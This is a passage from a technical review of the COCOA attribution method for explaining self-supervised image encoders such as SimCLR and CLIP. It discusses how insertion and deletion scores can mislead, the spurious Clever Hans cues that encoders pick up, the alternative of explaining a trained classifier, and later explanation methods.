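Partly blurred images are unlike most training images, so a model's output may reflect that difference as well as the loss of information. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested attribution methods on ImageNet classifiers with 11 ways of replacing pixels, including solid colours, noise and shuffling. The methods' rankings on deletion changed greatly with the replacement. Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the model was trained on. The insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and a map gains most by quickly making the image resemble the training data.

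Picard and colleagues proved that the best ranking of pixels depends on how removed pixels are replaced, even when the model is a weighted sum of pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. If removal sets a pixel to zero, the output loses $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking orders pixels by that product, as RISE and Integrated Gradients do for such a model. If removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change is $w_i/2$ whatever the pixel's value, so the best ranking orders pixels by $w_i$ alone.

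Blur was not among the 11 replacements, so the 80% figure may not hold for COCOA's tests. However, Elisha and colleagues tried blur, noise and other replacements with their own scores, and the trends stayed the same. Lin and colleagues' main comparison is also safer than one between attribution methods, because it keeps the method and the blur fixed and changes only the target, so any advantage blur gives RISE applies to all four targets.

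Researchers also disagree about how much a high insertion score proves. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce maps with the best possible scores. These maps also did well on other tests, including one for stability and one that randomises the model's weights, which suggests that the scores measure something real. Zhang and McMillan instead optimised maps directly for insertion, one image at a time. Their maps scored 0.849 on ResNet50, far above RISE's 0.480. When they disabled the internal features that had supported the model's original prediction, the optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while RISE's kept 38%. The optimised maps were leading the model to the right answer through different internal features from those it had used on the original image.

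The difference may arise because a method that searches separately for each image can find odd patterns that happen to trigger the class, while a network that must produce maps for many images has less freedom to do so. COCOA does not optimise for insertion, and RISE, which gave COCOA its best results here, did not show the problem in Zhang and McMillan's tests. Their finding is more a general warning against treating a higher score as a better explanation than a reason to doubt these results.

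Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that no single score can establish whether an explanation "accurately reflects the model". They prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even though each is a reasonable reading of that phrase. One criterion is whether the highlighted features are enough to keep the prediction, and another is whether the prediction fails without them. In a photograph of two dogs, highlighting one dog meets the first criterion but not the second. The choice of criterion has to depend on what the explanation is for.

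### No test with people

Petsiuk and colleagues left people out of the scoring because people's expectations are a poor guide to what a model uses. Someone asked to mark the important part of a photograph of a car on a road would outline the car, and would then give a low score to a map that correctly showed the model relying on the road.

COCOA is meant to answer questions that people ask, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether its maps help anyone understand an encoder or predict what it will do with a new image. Insertion and deletion scores don't measure this. In Poolpol and colleagues' study, the methods Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both had a deletion score of 0.336, yet their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different. A radiologist could draw different conclusions from the two maps, and the scores give no reason to prefer either.

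## What COCOA shows about models without labels

In addition to the scored tests, Lin and colleagues gave two demonstrations of COCOA's use. One examines how SimCLR recognises an image after it has been altered, and the other uses captions to query CLIP about objects in a photograph. Both use only a few images, which the researchers judged by eye.

### What survives when an image changes

Theories of why SimCLR works assume that altering a training image doesn't change its class. For example, a cropped photo of a spaniel should still be recognisable as a spaniel. Lin and colleagues wanted to find which parts of an image preserve its class.

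"Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations" used original images and altered versions of them as explicands. The alterations included flipping, cropping, removing the colour and shifting the colours, which are also part of SimCLR's training, as well as 90-degree rotations and cut-out patches, which are not. The corpus was the original image alone, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. RISE produced the maps, and a classifier trained on SimCLR's representations predicted the class of each version.

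| Image | Version | Predicted class | Highlighted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English springer spaniel | Original and familiar alterations | English springer | Face |
| English springer spaniel | Rotated | Llama | Body |
| French horn | Original and familiar alterations | French horn | Piping |
| French horn | Piping cut out | Wrong class | Player's face |
| Parachute | Correctly classified versions | Parachute | Parachute and parachutist together |

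Lin and colleagues conclude that the spaniel's face and the horn's piping preserve the class. The evidence is stronger for the horn, because cutting out the piping changed the prediction. The map made after the cut adds little evidence, since it could not have highlighted piping that was no longer there. A matching test for the spaniel would hide the upright dog's face and check whether the predicted class changes.

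The map of the rotated spaniel shows what the sideways dog still has in common with the upright one, mostly its body. It does not explain why the classifier chose "llama". A user could investigate that by keeping the rotated image as the explicand and using pictures of llamas as the corpus and pictures of springers as the foil.

Using a single image as the corpus also makes the results harder to interpret. The representation of one photograph of a springer spaniel may reflect the dog's pose and the lawn as well as the breed, and a foil of random images removes only what the photograph shares with images in general. A corpus of 20 other springers would show more directly what makes the image look like a springer.

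### Asking CLIP in words

With CLIP, the user can write the corpus instead of collecting it. Lin and colleagues used the caption "This is a photo of a P", where P is the object of interest. The foil was either the same caption for another object, Q, or a set of captions for the class names in CIFAR-100 other than P. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They ran RISE with 20,000 masks, four times as many as in their other experiments.

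With one caption on each side, the explanation target is

$$\gamma(x) = u(x)^T (t_P - t_Q),$$

where $u(x)$ is the image's scaled representation and $t_P$ and $t_Q$ are those of the captions. This is closely related to how CLIP works as a classifier. To choose between two captions, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant $k$, which is about 100 in the released models, and converts them to probabilities. The probability of P is then

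$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\gamma(x)}}.$$

When CLIP chooses between two captions, a contrastive similarity of only 0.03 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the favored caption. The COCOA map for the two captions explains this similarity, which determines CLIP's choice.

With the CIFAR-100 foil, COCOA located either the bicycle or the car in a photograph of both, depending on the caption. In a portrait of an astronaut, it likewise found either the woman's face or the rocket, and in another photograph it found the zebras whether the caption mentioned "zebra" or "stripes". When the foil was a single caption, COCOA separated a bee from a flower, a dog from a cat, and a mountain from the clouds. Explicand-centred maps of the same photographs were mostly scattered. On the mountain photograph, for instance, both the highest and the lowest scores were spread over the mountain and the clouds.

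For the last three photographs, Lin and colleagues also swapped the two captions, for example to look for the flower instead of the bee. Swapping only reverses the signs of the scores, so the second map is the first with its colours reversed, apart from random variation in the masks, and it adds almost no evidence.

Lin and colleagues call this use of COCOA zero-shot object localisation, meaning that it finds objects without training for that task. They did not compute a localisation score, and six photographs are too few to establish how often the method finds the right object. A larger test could use photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and count how often the highest-scored pixel lies inside the right outline.

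### When the model has not learned the corpus

Lin and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that COCOA cannot explain a corpus about which the model has learned nothing. The method still produces a map in this case, with no sign that anything is wrong. The average representations of two sets of images almost always differ a little by chance, so there is almost always a contrastive direction, and hiding pixels moves the explicand's representation along it at least slightly. In the CLIP demonstration, red marked the highest score in each map and blue the lowest, so a map of tiny, meaningless differences would look as vivid as any other.

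Lin and colleagues leave detecting such cases to future work. A simple check would be to set aside some corpus and foil examples, compute the contrastive direction from the rest, and measure how often a random held-out corpus example scores higher than a random held-out foil example. If this is close to 50%, the user should not trust the map.

The examples must be held out because those used to compute the direction will score well even if the encoder is useless. Suppose an encoder gave every image a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, and the corpus had 20 images. Each corpus image has a similarity of 1 with itself, which adds 1/20, or 0.05, to its average similarity to the corpus. A new image's average would typically be within about 0.005 of zero. The corpus images would therefore stand out clearly, even though the representations contain no information about what the images show.

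An encoder can also fail this check even when it has learned about the corpus. Contrastive corpus similarity includes the corpus only as the average of its scaled representations, so if half of the corpus lies on one side of the foil and half on the opposite side, the two halves cancel out. The user can look for this by splitting the corpus into more uniform groups and checking each one.

### Choosing the right comparison

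Passing the check shows that the encoder separates the corpus from the foil, but it may rely on something the user did not intend. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found several encoders that judged images similar for the wrong reasons. They used BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of features, one from each image.

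In one case, Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection that included COVID-19 cases. A classifier trained on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly labelled 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub images as positive. In the two pairs of COVID-positive images they show, BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the X-rays.

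The same data could mislead a COCOA user. If the corpus were COVID-positive images from GitHub and the foil were NIH images, the map might highlight the printed text. This would correctly show what the encoder responds to, but not whether the encoder had also learned anything about the disease. COVID-negative images from GitHub would be a better foil, because many of them probably have similar text, which would mostly cancel out. Comparing the two maps would help separate the effect of the disease from that of the source.

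Kauffmann and colleagues also found such cues in general-purpose encoders. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR used the truck. When the researchers added the logo to every image in a truck classification task, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In pictures of fish, SimCLR responded to the people rather than the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to SimCLR's training on cropped images, because a person in the centre of a picture is often enough to match two crops.

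This suggests another reading of Lin and colleagues' SimCLR maps. The parachute map highlighted the parachutist as well as the parachute, and the player's face remained important after the horn's piping was gone. SimCLR may be matching these images partly because they contain people, whatever else they show. A user could test this with a corpus of parachute images without people, or with a foil of images showing people doing other things.

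COCOA can reveal a cue that the user did not suspect, such as the logo, but only if the corpus and foil differ in that cue. If every truck in both sets carries the logo, its effect largely cancels out and the map probably won't show it. BiLRP does not require a foil, so it can still show a shared logo, but it explains only one pair of images at a time.

### Training a classifier instead

The main alternative to COCOA is to train a small classifier on the representations and explain its predictions. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, using encoders trained with labels to place images of the same class close together. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal activations by their influence on a class score, but these encoders output no class scores. The researchers therefore froze each encoder, trained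 a linear classifier on its representations and applied Grad-CAM to the combined network.

A trained classifier's accuracy on held-out images shows whether the representation separates the classes, so it serves as a check for unlearned classes. A classifier can also ignore differences that are not needed to tell the classes apart. Suppose one entry of a representation is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and another is 1 for images with grass. If 80% of the corpus dogs stand on grass and 20% of the foil images contain grass, the contrastive direction is (1, 0.6) before scaling effects, so grass counts more than half as much as the dog. A classifier trained on enough varied examples can learn to use only the dog entry.

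However, *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) showed that the resulting map depends on how the classifier was trained. Most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can completely change the map for a single class. Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers that differed only in this way and applied them to grids of images from different classes. With one classifier, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the image of the right class, and with the other, only 11.9% did.

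Training with a loss function that scores each class separately removes this ambiguity. For DINO, a self-supervised encoder, switching to such a loss raised the share of attribution on the correct image from 52% to 92% without changing the encoder.

Explaining the difference between two class scores also avoids the problem. If $w_P$ and $w_Q$ are the weights for two classes and $\Delta$ is the added vector, then

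$$(w_P + \Delta) - (w_Q + \Delta) = w_P - w_Q.$$

The foil therefore has a technical advantage as well as making the question clearer. COCOA's contrastive direction is already a difference between the corpus and the foil, and calculating it requires no training, so the same examples always give the same direction.

Gairola and colleagues also found that a linear classifier can miss some of what an encoder has learned. Replacing the classifier with a specially designed three-layer network raised DINO's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.6% to 73.1%. It also raised the share of attribution on the right image, measured with Integrated Gradients, from 70% to 89%. COCOA's target is linear in the scaled representation, so it probably has a similar weakness.

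### Classes absent from training

COCOA may be most useful when there are too few examples to train a reliable classifier, such as when a user asks about a class that the model never learned to predict. A linear classifier for the new class would have to set hundreds of weights from perhaps 20 positive examples. Many sets of weights would separate those examples from the negative ones perfectly, and the attribution map could depend on which set training found. COCOA avoids this problem by averaging the examples' representations.

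Lin and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it. In their experiments with ordinary classifiers and self-supervised encoders, the training data included images of every class they asked about. The limitation on unlearned corpora also matters most for unseen classes. A network trained to distinguish cats, ships and eight other classes doesn't need the details that separate a violin from a guitar, and may not preserve them. It might still represent both as wooden objects, in which case COCOA could explain what separates a violin from a ship but not from a guitar. The held-out check would show which comparisons the representation supports.

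### Later methods

Since COCOA, researchers have developed methods that explain representations faster or estimate how certain the explanations are. Most are still explicand-centred.

*Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for speed, NEM-U, which trains a second network to output a mask for each image. The training rewards masks that hide as much of the image as possible while keeping its representation close to the original. Once trained, NEM-U takes 0.002 seconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for RELAX and 0.072 for Integrated Gradients. COCOA with RISE should take about as long as RELAX for the same number of masks, because comparing with the corpus and foil adds only one dot product per mask. NEM-U might be adaptable to contrastive questions, but the simplest version would require training a new network for every corpus and foil, which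 would only be worthwhile for someone asking the same question about many images.

*REPEAT*, by Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, estimates how certain each pixel's importance is. Methods that use random masks give a slightly different map each time. REPEAT makes ten maps and marks a pixel as important in each map where its score is at least that map's average. If a pixel is important in a fraction $p$ of the maps, its uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the maps are evenly split. A pixel whose score varies a lot but is always above the map's average is therefore certainly important, though earlier methods would have given it a high uncertainty.

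REPEAT can use any method that involves randomness, so it should also work with COCOA and RISE. But it would measure only the uncertainty from the masks. If the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus, the contrastive direction is meaningless but stays the same in every run, so the ten maps may still agree closely. Drawing a different sample of corpus and foil examples for each map would give a more useful estimate, because the maps would then disagree if the direction depended on the choice of examples.

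LaFAM (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) is simpler still. It runs a convolutional network once, averages the last layer's activations at each location, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. On SimCLR, its highest-scored point fell on the main object in 92.1% of ImageNet pictures, against 88.3% for RELAX. It highlights every prominent object, so a photograph of a bicycle and a car gives the same map whichever object interests the user.

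LaFAM could, however, be adapted to COCOA's question. In many convolutional networks, the representation $f(x)$ is the average of the activation vectors $A_i$ at $n$ locations, often a 7 × 7 grid. Weighting the activations by the contrastive direction $d$, instead of equally, gives each location the score

$$\frac{d^T A_i}{n\,\|f(x)\|}.$$

These scores add up exactly to the explicand's contrastive corpus similarity. The map would be coarse, and each activation also reflects surrounding parts of the image, but computing the map would take one pass instead of thousands. Nobody appears to have compared such maps with those from RISE.

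None of the three papers tested COCOA. Møller et al. and Wickstrøm et al. cite it as an extension of earlier work on explaining representations, but compare their methods only with RELAX and label-free feature importance. Karjauv and Albayrak do not cite it. The comparisons therefore do not show whether the newer methods would do better than COCOA on contrastive questions.

Lee, COCOA's senior author, has continued to work on explaining models for use in science. In the abstract for a February 2026 Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center talk, *From Model Explanations to Discovery*, Lee wrote that explainable AI methods often work poorly on complex scientific datasets, especially high-dimensional ones such as measurements of gene activity. Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington lists interpretable representations and controllable foundation models among its research areas.

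In principle, COCOA could be used on gene data, with diseased cells as the corpus and healthy ones as the foil. The user would need another way to hide a feature, since a gene measurement cannot be blurred like a photograph. The results would also be harder to judge, because a reader can see that a map has highlighted a dog's face but would need laboratory experiments or other independent evidence to support a list of high-scoring genes.
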